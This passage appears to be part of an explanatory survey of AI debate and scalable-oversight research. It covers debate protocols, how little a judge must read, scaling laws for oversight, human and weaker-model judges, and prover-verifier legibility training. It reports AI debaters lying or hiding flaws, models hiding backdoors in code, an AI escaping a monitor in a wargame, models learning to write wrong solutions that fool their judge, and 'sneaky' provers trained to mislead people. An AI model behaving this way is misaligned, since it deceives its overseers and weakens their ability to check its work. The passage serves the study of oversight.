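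The number of ratings needed grows with K², where K measures how far the final answer can move when the probabilities at individual steps are slightly wrong. The number doesn't depend directly on the length of the argument, but the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million ratings of the disputed step even for K = 1. A tighter proof might show that far fewer are enough. With a hundred raters, though, the estimated share giving a particular answer would be accurate only to within about nine percentage points, so a debater could lie about that share by a small amount without being caught.

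*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires Alice to write everything out. She again breaks the problem into sub-claims, but Bob now gives each one a probability instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues from that sub-claim, so a person still judges only the end of one path. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it herself, she can't show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable, and she loses.

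Bob can also defeat some correct arguments this way. If he gives each of ten independent sub-claims a 95% chance of being true, a conclusion that needs all ten has only about a 60% chance, while one that needs any six has a chance of more than 99.9%. The protocol therefore assumes that Alice can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. If she can't, the protocol rejects her answer even if the answer is true. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

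This protocol guarantees only that honesty wins on average across questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Bob either wins by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of her sub-claims at random.

Suppose a claim in the database argument is true if at least six of its ten sub-claims are. If the claim is false, at most five are true, so if Alice says eight are true, she is lying about at least three. At each level, Bob then has at least a 3/8 chance of picking a lie. The table shows how many attempts he needs on average to reach a false claim at the bottom of six levels, if Alice lies as little as possible.

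| Sub-claims Alice says are true | Lies among them, at least | Average attempts over six levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 64 |
| 8 | 3 | 360 |
| 7 | 2 | 1,838 |
| 6 | 1 | 46,656 |

If all ten sub-claims had to be true and only one at each level was a lie, the search would take a million attempts on average. The machines can do most of this searching, since Bob can predict how a person would judge the claim at the end of a path. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can only ask a person individual questions and uses no other information about how people judge.

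An opponent may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which a single machine proves its answer to the judge, even when the computation relies on human judgements.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that a judge has to inspect. Suppose a computation consists of s simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of each, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that operation and the two inputs to it, for a total of

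log₂ s + 3

bits. This is 23 bits for a million operations and 33 for a billion. They prove that every problem debate can decide efficiently requires only on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the question. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, no protocol can manage with fewer than log n. As with Aaronson's limit on agreement, a judge hardly needs to read more when the machines know more.

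The debaters in this model are again all-powerful, and Alice still has to write a million results that almost nobody will read. Reading 23 bits may also take a person a long time. The judge in the model checks one logical operation, but a person might need an hour to decide whether a study has a serious flaw. If the smallest steps in a more capable agent's argument are harder to judge, the person has more work even when checking the same number of steps.

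Irving and colleagues consider a dispute about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The dispute ends in an inference full of terms the judge has never seen. The judge may still be able to check the logic, much as an amateur can count the score in a game of Go between two masters. Irving and colleagues leave open whether people can do this reliably.

### Oversight across a 400-point gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, as a scale of general capability. A 400-point lead on this scale, as in chess, means winning about ten contests out of eleven.

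Curves fitted to the results give estimates of how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, all of which must succeed, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
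| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a malfunction that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

At this gap, the estimate gives debate hardly any advantage over guessing. Debate looks much better than the other games because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the others. The underlying results were more encouraging, since more capable judges did better on the main set of questions, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the attackers gained more from extra capability than the auditors did.

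The debates were simple three-round exchanges without the safeguards of the newer protocols. All the overseers were also language models, so the results don't show how much less capable than the debaters a person could be and still judge well.

### People and weaker models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and related methods on 507 people. They chose ten topics in science and technology that few people know much about, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, so reading the whole debate took perhaps two and a half minutes.

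Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one of the two statements, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate helped, but only took people from somewhat worse than guessing to slightly better. With about 90 people in the debate group, the difference between 57.6% and 50% could be due to chance.

Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but it took several people's time. In a larger pool of participants, 61.3% of all verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of verdicts were that confident, so a principal who relied on them would need another way to settle most questions.

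Weaker models benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop may be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), strong models proposed and criticised solutions to programming and logic problems, and weaker models judged them. Criticism helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. If this also holds for human judges, a busy person could read the answer and one objection, then spend the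 remaining time checking the objection.

The judge's weaknesses matter more during training, because a model can learn to exploit them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic largely prevented this and raised the best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. With an even weaker judge, one more round of argument made up for the difference. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in training than Elasky and colleagues found them in individual judgements.

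Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words because the judge favoured length. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. The limit also saves reading time, but it can leave too little room to explain a subtle objection.

### Answers written to be checked

A developer can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that when they trained a model only to get correct answers to school mathematics problems, people struggled to check its solutions in limited time. They therefore trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions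 when it played a "sneaky" role.

As training progressed, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately, even though the training had used only a small model as the reader. They judged the sneaky solutions less accurately, so the training also produced a model better at misleading people.

The helpful model was less accurate than one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful model's accuracy at 60% and the other's at 80%. Suppose a person can't check the more accurate model's solutions and accepts them all, but with the helpful model accepts every right solution and catches nine in ten wrong ones. Out of 100 problems, the more accurate model yields 80 right answers and 20 undetected errors, and the helpful model yields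 60 right answers and 4 undetected errors. The helpful model is the better choice if an undetected error does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check, without changing the answer. In their tests with small models, the solver's answers were correct 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the ordinary method. They suggest that the ordinary method may have scored lower partly because the model had no chance to reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

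A rewritten solution can show that an answer is right without showing how the first model found it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so people may have to rely more on explanations written for them afterwards.

### What the person still has to say

The holiday debate works only because the judge can say which of two destinations they prefer. Alice and Bob can find out how long an expedited passport takes, but not whether the judge would rather see glaciers or lie on a beach. If a hired rater judges the debate instead, the agents will look for the holiday that the rater would like.

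Honest debaters may also have aims that the principal doesn't share. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that they can follow the rules and still disclose information in the debate that they should have kept private. A judge who only decides which answer is correct has no reason to penalise this.

For the database, a debate could let the owner confirm in a minute that no other department relies on the old layout. The agent would still have to ask whether faster reports are worth a day without the database, because only the owner can say. Even if the agent proves the restructuring will work, it needs the owner's permission to begin.
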